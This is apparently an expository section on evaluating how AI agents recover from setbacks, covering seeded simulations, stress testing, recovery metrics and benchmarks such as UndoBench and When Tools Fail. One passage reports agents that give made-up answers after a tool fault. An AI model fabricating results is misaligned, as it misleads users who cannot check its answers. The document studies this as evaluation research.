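A simulator gets its random numbers from a *pseudorandom number generator*, a program that turns a seed into a fixed sequence of numbers that look random. Many simulators use a single generator for everything. An extra action by the agent may then use up a number and shift all the later ones.

Suppose the shop's sequence begins 0.51, 0.93, 0.64, 0.01, 0.37, 0.80. The simulator takes the next number each morning, and the supplier fails if that number is below 0.02. The simulator also takes a number to set the quote whenever the agent asks for a price. On day 2, three agents with the same seed ask for different numbers of quotes.

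| Quotes on day 2 | Number on day 3 | Number on day 4 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.01 | The supplier fails on day 4 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.37 | The supplier fails on day 3 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.80 | The supplier doesn't fail on either day |

The third agent avoids the failure because its second quote used up the 0.01, and every later failure moves too. Comparing the three final balances would mix the agents' decisions with luck, which a tester might believe the common seed had removed. A control run has the same problem, since it no longer matches the run with the setback once the agent behaves differently.

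Researchers who simulate epidemics have studied this for longer. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains that two matched simulations diverge quickly after their first difference because their random numbers no longer line up. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) gives the example of a vaccine that prevents one infection. This changes which random numbers everyone else receives, so people who catch the disease later may have different incubation periods and recovery times for no medical reason.

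The remedy is to tie each random number to a particular event instead of a place in the sequence. The shop's simulator could compute a number from the seed and the label "supplier, day 4". That number would be the same however many quotes came before it. *CEO-BENCH* partly solves the problem by giving each component of the simulation its own generator. If the agent pays for market research, it discovers new customer groups in the same order whatever it has done elsewhere. But an extra action that draws from a component's generator still changes the later random numbers in that component.

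The choice of label also affects whether methods face the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* describes its fault conditions as matched across methods, but it computes the seed for each possible fault from several items, including the task, the step number and the method under test. Taken literally, including the method would give two methods different faults at the same step. Including the step number is a smaller problem. Once an agent makes an extra call, the fault planned for step 7 hits a different piece of work.

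### Searching for rare disasters

Random schedules are a poor way to find rare disasters. With 1,000 in cash, the passive agent goes bankrupt only if at least five outages come in close succession. If the supplier can fail again as soon as deliveries resume, the fastest such schedule has failures on days 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Its probability is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. Many other schedules also bankrupt the agent, but together they account for fewer than one run in 10,000. A tester who ran the shop 100 times would almost certainly see no bankruptcy.

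In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used a learning program, instead of chance, to choose the disturbances at each step and search for failures. Pinto and colleagues' adversary did something similar in training, but here the aim is to find the *most likely* route to a failure. Without that aim, a test of a self-driving car might keep finding the same unlikely collision, in which an oncoming car swerves into its lane at the last moment.

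The search program receives three kinds of reward:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without one, a penalty that grows with the distance by which the system missed failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program scores highest for the most likely route to a failure. In the shop, a day without a failure lowers its score by 0.02 and a failure lowers it by 3.9. A perfect search against the passive agent would return the five failures on days 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

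The program can choose the seed for each step and return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds, so it doesn't need access to the simulator's hidden state. Lee and colleagues used this method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. With three aircraft, they found 25 near-collisions in 100 encounters. Some came from contradictory messages between the aircraft, a weakness the developers already knew about.

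The search looked for failures in encounters that were already dangerous, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often aircraft nearly collide. The search may also have missed ways for the other 82 encounters to end in failure. The results depend on the assumed probabilities, too. Lee and colleagues thought that some of the sudden manoeuvres they found were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that real pilots receive.

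A schedule found by attacking one agent is also an unfair test for comparing it with another. Lee and colleagues extended their method to search for failures that occur in a new system but not in the old one. They found such failures in ten of 2,700 encounters, and judged these cases to be very rare in actual flight. Developers releasing a new version of an agent could use the same approach to look for setbacks that only the old version survives.

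Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for starting conditions that were likely to make an agent fail. One of their agents controlled a simulated human body and fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need more than 300,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more runs than the agent's whole training took. The researchers used records from earlier stages of training, when the agent still fell often, to predict which starting positions were dangerous. When they tested the most dangerous positions first, the agent fell after a median of 33 runs. For a simulated car, the number of runs before a crash dropped from 1,000 to 5. The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions, so it could miss kinds of failure that those versions didn't show.

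### Correcting for extra disasters

If a tester makes setbacks more common in order to see more of them, the average result no longer describes the original environment. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each run a weight of *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability of its events in the original environment and *q* their probability in the test. The estimated rate of bankruptcy is then

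(1/*n*) × the sum of the weights of all bankrupt runs,

where *n* is the total number of runs. The estimate is correct on average, provided that every event which can lead to bankruptcy in the original environment can also occur in the test.

Suppose a tester raises the shop's daily failure rate from 0.02 to 0.10. Treating the 100 days as independent draws, a run with *k* failures gets the weight

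(0.02/0.10)^*k* × (0.98/0.90)^(100 − *k*).

A run with 2 failures has a weight of about 168, and a run with 10 has a weight of about 0.0002. If the tester carries out 1,000 runs, one bankruptcy in a run with 2 failures adds almost 17 percentage points to the estimated bankruptcy rate, while one in a run with 10 adds practically nothing. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a few runs. Runs with at most 2 failures make up 68% of runs in the original environment, but the tester can expect only about two of them among the 1,000.

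How much precision is lost depends on what is being estimated. The high failure rate works well for estimating the chance of bankruptcy if the agent goes bankrupt only in runs with many failures, because it produces plenty of those runs and their weights are all small. For estimating the average final balance, however, the 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about one, by the usual measure. A smaller increase in the failure rate is much safer. At a daily rate of 0.04, the effective sample size is about 350, and the share of runs with five or more failures still rises from 5% to 37%.

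Uesato and colleagues used their predictions to choose *q*, the distribution of starting conditions. The best choice weights each condition's original probability by the square root of its probability of failure, so dangerous conditions appear more often but the others are still tested. To estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the simulated car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the simulated body.

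Even 750 runs of a long simulation with a language model would be expensive. In *CEO-BENCH*, the best run of Claude Fable 5 cost $265 in fees, so 750 runs at that price would cost about $200,000. A tester could first search for dangerous schedules with an older, cheaper model or a scripted agent, then run the expensive model only on those. But a scripted agent is unlikely to trust a fraudulent supplier or misread an e-mail, so the search would probably miss disasters that begin that way.

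## Measuring recovery and separating skill from luck

If an agent completes 63 of 100 tasks despite a setback, some of the other 37 may have been too hard for it even without the setback. It may also have drawn an unusually easy or hard schedule of setbacks. To measure recovery, a tester has to separate it from ordinary competence and then from luck.

### Three success rates

Suppose a tester runs each of *N* tasks twice, once with the setback and once as a control run. Let *C* be 1 if the control run of a task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *F* be the same for the run with the setback. Three rates follow from these:

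- control success rate = ΣC / *N*
- raw recovery rate = ΣF / *N*
- conditional recovery rate = ΣCF / ΣC

The *conditional recovery rate* counts only the tasks whose control run succeeded. Two invented agents show why this matters.

| Agent | Control runs passed | Runs with the setback passed | Passed both | Conditional recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 54 | 90% |
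| B | 90 of 100 | 63 of 100 | 63 | 70% |

B has the higher raw recovery rate because it can do more of the tasks, but A's performance drops far less when something goes wrong. B is still the better choice for someone who needs the work done, while a developer who wants to improve recovery can learn more from A.

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* instead counts recoveries per fault. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), and one that also reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Without a control run, a task that the agent could never have done counts as a failed recovery. The samples are also so small that, even if all the faults were independent, the difference of 13.6 points would have a standard error of nearly 9 points.

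Conditional rates can also mislead, because they score each agent only on the tasks it passes in its control runs. The 60 tasks that A can do are probably easier than the 90 that B can do, and easy tasks may also be easier to recover on after a setback. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that both agents pass in their control runs. If an agent passes no control runs, its rate is undefined.

Testers also need to look at absolute success rates. Some tests restart an agent from a saved point after a failure, try several next actions, and check whether repeated experiments pick the same best action. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, prove that this check can fail to distinguish an agent that usually recovers from one that hardly ever does. If two actions with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 are each tried once, only the better action succeeds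 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), only the other succeeds 8% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 74%. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the three figures are the same, since 0.2 × 0.9 is also 18%. More attempts don't help, because the chances of each action winning or tying remain the same in both cases at every sample size.

### Time, lost output, ruin and harm

A pass/fail result does not show when or how an agent recovered. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point with a study by Zhao and colleagues, who annotated 1,794 agent runs step by step and treated failure as a process with onset, development and recovery phases. Long simulations need measures that track these phases.

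*Time to recovery* is the time from the setback until performance returns to a chosen share of its level in the control run, such as 95%. The tester has to fix this threshold in advance, because an agent that quickly returns to 90% but never reaches 95% will look good under one threshold and bad under the other. Runs that never recover are a bigger problem, because they have no recovery time to average. Suppose two agents each face the same ten setbacks and recover from the first nine in a day each. The first agent never recovers from the tenth, and the second recovers from it in 11 days. Averaging the recovery times gives 1 day for the first agent and 2 days for the second, although the second did better. A tester can avoid this by reporting the share of runs that have recovered by day 1, day 5, day 10 and so on.

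The same caution applies to *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, which measures the seconds from the start of the recovery procedure to a settled outcome, but only for successful recoveries. The median was 1.09 seconds on a Windows computer and 0.28 seconds on a Linux server. All 138 applicable recoveries succeeded, so leaving out failures didn't affect these medians, but it could for a system that fails some recoveries.

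In short tasks, researchers can count extra steps instead of measuring recovery time. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* subtracts an agent's average number of steps in fault-free runs from its number of steps with a fault. A timeout added about half a step, a missing tool 1.47 steps and a renamed parameter 1.85. The environment capped runs at 15 tool calls, and 27% reached that limit, so some of the true increases may be larger.

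*Lost output* is the total shortfall against the control run over the whole period. In the simulated shop, one mid-run failure costs the passive agent 400 and the agent that buys the backup 140. Lost output is usually the most useful single number for a business, but it can hide a small chance of disaster. The *ruin rate*, the share of runs that reach a point of no return, measures that chance directly but takes many more runs to estimate. When the shop starts with 100 in cash, an early first failure bankrupts the passive agent in 9.6% of runs, so a tester who looks at five runs has a 60% chance of seeing no such bankruptcy.

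Finally, an agent can do harm while it recovers, or instead of recovering. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the best of four agents, based on DeepSeek-V4, recovered correctly in 67.6% of runs with a fault and gave a made-up answer in 5.5%. The agent based on Claude Haiku recovered almost as often but made up answers more than three times as often. The two would look similar if compared only on recovery rates, but a user who can't check the answers would be much safer with the DeepSeek agent.

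One remedy is to count a run as a success only if it did no such damage. *Atomix* (2026), a system that wraps an agent's tool calls in reversible transactions, checks the final state for leftovers, duplicate effects and unfinished reversals. At a fault probability of 30%, its full version completed 57% of customer-service tasks cleanly, while six of the seven alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. The seventh, which returned to a saved state and replayed the work, completed 53%, but 30 tasks per condition are too few to distinguish that result statistically from the full version's. This strict definition of success counts an unfinished task and a customer charged twice as the same kind of failure, so the tester should also report the harm separately.

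### A charge without a confirmation

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) applies the conditional recovery rate to a setback that also affects ordinary software. For example, an agent asks a payment service to renew a subscription. The service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only an error, so it can't tell whether the charge went through. The customer may pay twice if the agent repeats the request, but if the charge failed and the agent doesn't retry, the subscription lapses.

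The benchmark has 36 workflows in eight areas of business software, such as payments, databases and messaging. The main study used 12 of them, which the researchers had held back during development. They combined these with two models, two agent frameworks, three ways of handling errors and 20 seeds, giving

12 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 2,880 paired trials.

Each trial consists of a control run and a run in which a write succeeds but its confirmation is lost. Programs then check the final state of the simulated services and the log of every change. A duplicate charge counts as a failure even if everything else is correct.

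The control success rate was 83.54% (2,406 of 2,880). The raw recovery rate was 39.03% (1,124 of 2,880), and the conditional recovery rate was 46.72% (1,124 of 2,406). Even on work they could do, the agents failed more than half the time when one confirmation went missing. The most common way of handling errors, *naive retry*, repeats a failed call up to three times. It caused duplicate effects in 53.33% of its trials.

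The average hides an almost all-or-nothing pattern across workflows. One workflow has no conditional rate because every control run failed. Among the other 11, naive retry recovered in every trial on three workflows and in none on five. Retrying the creation of a software release tag does no harm because the system rejects the duplicate, but retrying a page to an on-call engineer sends a second page. The 46.72% average therefore depends heavily on which services the designers included, so it doesn't measure the agent alone.

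The main alternative to naive retry was the *idempotency key*, a label that an agent reuses when it repeats a request, so that the service can recognise the repeat and not carry it out again. Conditional recovery was 53.49% with keys and 42.77% with naive retry. The difference of 10.72 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.00 to 24.23 and a p-value of 1.00 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study did not establish a statistically significant overall advantage. Only three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognises the keys. Two of these were payment tasks, where recovery rose to 100%, from 40% on one and 65% on the other. The third had no room to improve.

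The main study used two small Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. Two newer models tested in an extension also failed to cope.

| Model | Control success | Conditional recovery, naive retry | Duplicate effects, naive retry | Conditional recovery, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.69% | 21.08% | 65.62% | 33.33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.71% | 21.89% | 51.25% | 33.07% |

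With naive retry, both recovered less often than the Llama models had, but their confidence intervals (about 3% to 44% and 0% to 50%) are too wide to conclude that they are worse. The advantage of keys again narrowly missed statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.053.

Sah and colleagues then kept the agents the same and switched all 12 workflows to services that recognise repeated requests. The newer models recovered in 97.24% of the trials they were competent to do, with no duplicates. Most of their earlier failures had come from retrying against services that treated each retry as a new request. A developer who attributed the original 21% to a defect in the model's reasoning would have tried to fix the model rather than the services.

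The timing of the fault mattered as much. With naive retry, the newer models recovered in 78.44% of competent trials when the connection failed before the write, and in 21.48% when it failed afterwards. Neither naive retry nor keys led to recovery on any of the four workflows where the fault interrupted a series of changes halfway. Checking the service's state before retrying helped on one of the four. On the others, the check gave a misleading result, or the agent had no permitted way to repair what it found.

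A test with only one kind of fault can also reward a habit that happens to suit that fault. Sah and colleagues later tested checking before retrying on the main setback, the lost confirmation. On seven workflows the check was impossible, so the method did not repeat the write, and it succeeded in every competent trial. This success was almost guaranteed, because the write had always gone through in this test. If half the faults had occurred before the write, with the same error message, not retrying would have left half the tasks undone.

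### No duplicates, but no recovery either

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, from November 2026, treats suppressing duplicates and solving the problem as separate, a distinction the 97.24% might obscure. It examines the software that carries out an agent's actions while holding the model's decisions fixed. The author collected 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases, then replayed the same responses under every combination of fault and safeguard. This removes the model's randomness from the comparison, but it also means the study can't show how a model would react to the uncertainty.

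The full version of the software keeps a permanent record of each action and gives it a fixed identifier that the target system can match. After a crash, the software checks whether the action took effect in the target system, a step called *reconciliation*. Across 200 crashes and replayed requests, the full version never repeated an effect, while three simpler versions each repeated effects 117 times.

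Switching off only reconciliation still produced no duplicate effects, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an effect, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. Removing the record of actions and the functions that depend on it reduced successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300, again without duplicates. All of these versions would get a perfect score on a measure that counted only duplicate effects.

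The two papers seem to disagree because they define success differently. Sah and colleagues judge the final state of the services. A repeated request with a recognised key leaves that state correct, and the reply lets the agent carry on. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* also requires the software to end up with a correct record of what happened. Without reconciliation, the software reported an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of sending it again. The first definition may be enough for an operator who only cares whether the customer paid exactly once, but an operator who has to answer the customer's questions needs the second.

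The full version, with all these safeguards, handled about one seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action finished without stored evidence, so when the author made evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. A recovery rate that ignores speed and unfinished work would not reflect either drawback.

### A second control run

The conditional recovery rate has a further problem, which is clearest in a thought experiment. Suppose an agent always passes half of its tasks and passes the other half 60% of the time, purely by chance. Its control success rate is 80%. Now introduce a setback that has no effect at all. The agent passes both runs of a task with probability 1 in the first half and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the second, so its conditional recovery rate is

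(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36) / 0.8 = 85%.

Some tasks passed the control run by luck and failed the next run without it, which makes the harmless setback appear to have ruined 15% of the runs that would have succeeded. Dividing the raw recovery rate by the control success rate avoids this error here, since 80% divided by 80% is 1, but it no longer compares results task by task.

The conditional rate should therefore be compared with the results of a second control run, not with 100%. The tester runs each task twice without the setback and calculates how often a task that passed the first time passes again. If this happens 85% of the time and conditional recovery is 70%, the setback accounts for 15 points of the 30-point shortfall and chance for the other 15. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea in a null test, which compares two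 samples from the same model to show how much difference appears when nothing has changed.

The size of the correction depends on how consistent the agent is from run to run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks and not from repeated runs of the same task. In the thought experiment, the variance between tasks is 0.04 and the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the correlation is 0.25. For tasks marked pass or fail, a little algebra gives

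conditional rate with a harmless setback = *m* + ICC × (1 − *m*),

where *m* is the control success rate and ICC the intraclass correlation. This again yields 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 85%. If every task had the same chance of success, the ICC would be 0 and the conditional rate would fall all the way to 80%. If each task always passed or always failed, the rate would be 100% and a single control run would be enough.

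*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* counts a recovery when a run with a fault leaves the environment in exactly the same state as the same model's fault-free run. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, which shows how much a second control run can change a conclusion.

| Condition | Agreement with a fault-free run |
|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
| Wrong value returned | 60.4% |
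| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Recovery after a timeout is less than 4 points below the 63.3% baseline, a difference within the range of chance, and only the missing tool clearly lowers recovery. Comparing these figures with 100% instead would make a timeout appear to cause four runs in ten to fail. The baseline varied widely between models, from 84.4% for a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7% for three others, so each model needs its own. The measure is also strict, because a run may fail it by ending in a different state that would satisfy the user equally well.

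UndoBench passes the same check comfortably. Two of its experiments with the newer models included control runs for the same tasks, models, frameworks and seeds. One set had 756 passes and the other had 759, with 743 in common. Agents facing a harmless setback would therefore score about 98%, so chance can explain almost none of the drop to 21%. Chance also can't explain the drop to 78.44% for failures before the write, so even a fault that an agent can safely handle by retrying lowered these agents' scores by about 20 points.

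### The same schedule for both agents

Both the model and the schedule of setbacks introduce luck into the results. The simulated shop uses no language model, so it shows how much the schedule alone can affect them.

If a supplier has a 2% chance of failing each day, the number of failures over 100 days has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Suppose each failure costs the passive agent 400 and the agent with the backup 140, ignoring overlaps and failures near the end. The agent with the backup finishes 2 × 260 = 520 ahead on average. But if each agent runs once on its own random schedule, the passive agent ends up richer in about one comparison in five, because its supplier failed less often.

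A general rule for the difference between two random quantities shows what to do about this:

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var *X* + Var *Y* − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*).

Let *X* be the final balance with the backup and *Y* the passive agent's balance. Their standard deviations are 140 × 1.4 = 196 and 400 × 1.4 = 560. With separate schedules the two balances are independent and the covariance is zero, so the standard deviation of the difference is

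√(196² + 560²) = 593.

With five runs each, the standard error of the average difference is 593/√5, or about 265. The expected difference of 520 is about twice that, so roughly half of such experiments would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

If both agents face identical schedules of setbacks, a bad year for one is also a bad year for the other. The covariance is 140 × 400 × 1.4² = 109,760, so the variance of the difference falls from 352,016 to 132,496. The standard deviation is now 260 × 1.4 = 364, and the standard error over five pairs is about 163. The tester gains this precision without any extra runs of the shop. In a real simulator, this requires separate random numbers for the setbacks.

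Simulation researchers have long called this method *common random numbers*. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), which covers models of factories, call centres and warehouses, calls it probably the most widely used way of reducing variance. In an epidemiological example, *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* reports that the method cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 38 in one comparison and 3 in another. The correlation between matched runs was lower when a treatment reached 90% of the simulated patients than when it reached 10%, presumably because a larger intervention changes more of the original course of events.

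*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) applies the rule to a simulated economy of 100 households. A learning program set the taxes, and in one version it could also provide a basic income. When the program's goal combined output with equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. Across 44 runs, the 95% confidence interval was −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis treated the runs as independent, and −0.052 to −0.027 when it paired them by seed. Only the paired interval excludes zero, which would mean no effect on inequality.

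The correlations between the paired runs were high, from 0.68 to 0.99. They should be lower in tests of language-model agents, because Sharma's seed fixed everything, including how the program learned, while the seed of an agent test usually fixes only the environment. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise than unpaired runs would. This could happen if one agent in the shop profited from shortages, for example by selling emergency stock at a high price, so that it did best in the years when the other agent did worst.

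### How many runs are needed

The same variance determines how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of runs per agent is

*n* = 7.85 × Var(*X* − *Y*) / *d*².

The table applies this to the shop. In the second and third rows, a better agent that loses 160 per failure replaces the passive one. The third row also adds independent random variation to each run, with a standard deviation of 100, such as a language model might produce.

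| Losses per failure | Runs per agent, separate schedules | Runs per agent, identical schedules |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 140 | 11 | 4 |
| 160 and 140 | 435 | 4 |
| 160 and 140, with random variation from the model | 533 | 102 |

When the formula gives only a handful of runs, that number is somewhat too low. Still, pairing clearly helps most when two agents are similar, which is when testers most need help. But as the third row shows, identical schedules can't remove randomness that comes from the model itself.

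Chance can change an agent's score considerably between attempts at the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 in another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks for every configuration. The overall score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt was counted.

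Setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which should make it choose the most probable word every time, did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at this setting, the model produced the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. If a tester had injected a fault into the first run, they might easily have blamed the fault for the misplaced change.

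From the variation they measured, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement of 2 points takes about 9 passes through all 500 tasks for each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. These numbers come from the formula above, using a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points for each agent. Large effects need far fewer passes. The drop from 83.54% to 39.03% in UndoBench would show up in almost any sensible design, but some could miss the gap of under 4 points for timeouts in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

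Rare outcomes need the most runs to measure. In the low-cash shop, first failures ruin 9.6% of the passive agent's runs and 2% of the runs with the backup. A tester using separate schedules would need about 145 runs per agent to detect that difference reliably, compared with 11 for the difference in final balances in the ordinary shop. In a long and expensive simulation, the average balance over five runs may therefore be informative, but the ruin rate from those runs is close to worthless.

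### Many runs of few tasks

Running one task 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for that task but little evidence about any other. Testers therefore have to treat all runs of a task as one cluster when they calculate the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered comparisons, with and without pairing. According to the documentation of *evalci* (2026), a later software package, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

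In UndoBench the factor is even larger. If each task has *k* runs, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC gives a rough effective sample size. Naive retry nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on a given workflow, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.73 among the 11 workflows with a defined rate. With about 73 competent trials per workflow, the total of 802 carries about as much information about new workflows as 15 independent trials. This explains why an advantage of more than 10 points for idempotency keys could be statistically inconclusive even with 1,920 paired trials. Adding twenty workflows would have helped far more than adding twenty seeds, which would have made little difference.

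*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* has a more extreme example. When the confirmation was lost or delayed, simpler versions of the software repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version never did. Treating the trials as independent gives an adjusted p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹. But the trials reuse only 12 cases, of which eight favoured the full version and four were tied. The paper's illustrative calculation using these cases gives a p-value of 0.008, or about 0.10 after a cautious correction for 13 comparisons. The full version's advantage is very probably real, since the mechanism is well understood, but the number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The Windows and Linux results aren't independent confirmation, because both used the same cases and recorded responses.

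### A simple agent as a yardstick

A recovery rate of 55% is hard to interpret without knowing what rate was achievable, even with enough tasks and matched schedules. A simple agent that follows fixed rules can provide a reference point.

In *Alpha*, the scripted controller and the language-model agent each went through 75 matched runs. The script succeeded in 64% and the agent in 44%. The whole difference came from the 15 runs in which the test corrupted the planner's output. The script succeeded in all of these and the agent in none. The gap is therefore not evidence of a general weakness in the agent, since in the other 60 runs, which had no setback or only physical disturbances, both succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the same 27.

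The scripted controller's results show that the 27 failures it shared with the language model are poor evidence against the model. They do not support the paper's stronger conclusion that the model has no deficit in reasoning under physical disturbances. When two very different planners get the same result in every run, the physics of the scene may have decided the outcome, whatever either of them planned. If so, the test could not reveal a deficit even if there were one.

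Two simple agents are better than one, because they can mark both ends of a scale. In the shop, the passive agent could represent no response and the agent with the backup a competent one. The score on a given schedule is then

(agent's balance − passive balance) / (balance with the backup − passive balance).

After one failure mid-run, the two reference balances are 3,600 and 3,860, so an agent that ends with 3,795 scores 0.75. This scale removes much of the effect of luck in the schedule, and it doesn't reward an agent for profits it would have made by doing nothing. Scores can exceed 1 because the upper reference balance reflects a competent response, not the best possible one. An agent that saw the warning signs and bought the backup a day early would end with 3,940 and score 1.31.

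The scale's formula divides by zero when the two reference agents do equally well, as in a run without failures. Summing the numerators and denominators separately over all schedules before dividing avoids this. The choice of rules for the scripted agent matters more, because an agent that reads hidden state or knows the setbacks in advance sets an unfair standard.

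## What happens when tools break and plans are blocked

In tasks that take minutes or hours, blocking a tool often reduces an agent's successes by between a third and two thirds, even when another route to the goal is open. Some agents can't find the other route, and some find it but don't take it. When a tool returns a wrong value without an error, agents often carry on using that value.

### A blocked function and a way round it

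*Hell or High Water*, the 2025 database test by Wang and colleagues, is the simplest case. The agent can use 4,450 functions, far too many to list in a prompt, so it describes what it needs to a search tool and then writes code that calls one of the functions in the results. In runs with a setback, that function returns a message that it is currently unavailable and that the agent should try a different one.

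| Model | Success without the block | Success with the block | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% | 55% |

Gemini had the highest success rate in both conditions, but some weaker models kept at least as large a share of their successes. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.

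The most common error was a failed search. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12% to 26%, the function appeared but the agent never used it. These figures include tasks that the agent would have failed even without the block, so they don't show how many failures the block caused.

Another experiment also suggests that searching was the main difficulty. Wang and colleagues removed the search tool and listed the functions in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the three relevant functions, blocking one hardly affected Qwen 2.5. When they added about 80 irrelevant functions, its accuracy with a relevant function blocked was below 40%. Qwen evidently understood the error message and could switch to a substitute when the list was short, but it had trouble picking one out of many. The paper's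 conclusion that agents struggle to adapt to feedback seems too broad for this result.

### Faults with and without an error message

*When Tools Fail* varies the type of fault. Its 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and emailing the result, use 270 simulated tools. Each task has one version without a fault and four with one. The fault either produces an error message or is silent, and it is either temporary or permanent. A silent fault returns data that are in the right format but make no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. After a permanent fault, the agent has to use other tools, or stop and report the problem if there are none.

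The table shows success rates for four of the nine models with an ordinary prompt.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.00% | 71.25% | 56.50% | 42.00% |
| Temporary, with a message | 49.00% | 59.75% | 36.50% | 42.25% |
| Permanent, with a message | 27.00% | 30.00% | 22.75% | 18.75% |
| Temporary, silent | 5.75% | 6.75% | 9.50% | 3.25% |
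| Permanent, silent | 6.00% | 9.00% | 7.25% | 2.25% |

Without faults, Claude had the highest success rate of all nine models. But it lost over a third of its successes to temporary errors that a single retry would have fixed, while Qwen lost none. A model's success rate without faults is therefore a poor predictor of how it handles even the easiest kind of fault. With silent faults, all four models tested failed more than 90% of the tasks. Their most common mistake was to accept the wrong output and continue.

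The figures for permanent faults may be somewhat too low. A quarter of the tasks have no alternative route, so the correct response is to stop. But the ordinary prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task and doesn't mention stopping. An agent that followed this instruction literally would fail all of those tasks.

Having an alternative route helped only in simple tasks. Averaged over all models, agents did best when one tool or a short series of tools could replace the broken one. They did worse when there was no substitute, and worse still when several branches of the plan had interchangeable parts. In the most complex tasks, the shortest solution took 11 steps on average and the agent had at most 25, so it couldn't take many wrong turns.

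### Lookalike tools

*PlanBench-XL*, the retail test by Liu and colleagues, requires agents to search for tools and cope with silent faults. The agent sees only the tools its searches return, at most 30 at a time, and has 100 turns. If it searches for a blocked tool, it gets a lookalike instead. One kind returns an error message. Another returns a useless value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. A third does a related but different job, such as looking up the status of an order.

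Without blocking, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 77.06% of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 63.08%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 52.19%, GPT-5.4 in 51.90% and Llama 3.3 in 18.96%. The paper's headline result, GPT-5.4's fall from 51.90% to 11.36%, comes from the harshest condition, in which only the longest route to the answer was left. In the standard condition, which also leaves one route, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 30% of tasks. That is about 58% of its success rate without blocking, compared with 22% in the harshest condition. Liu and colleagues' analysis of failures under blocking leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear how the model that did best without blocking fails when tools are blocked.

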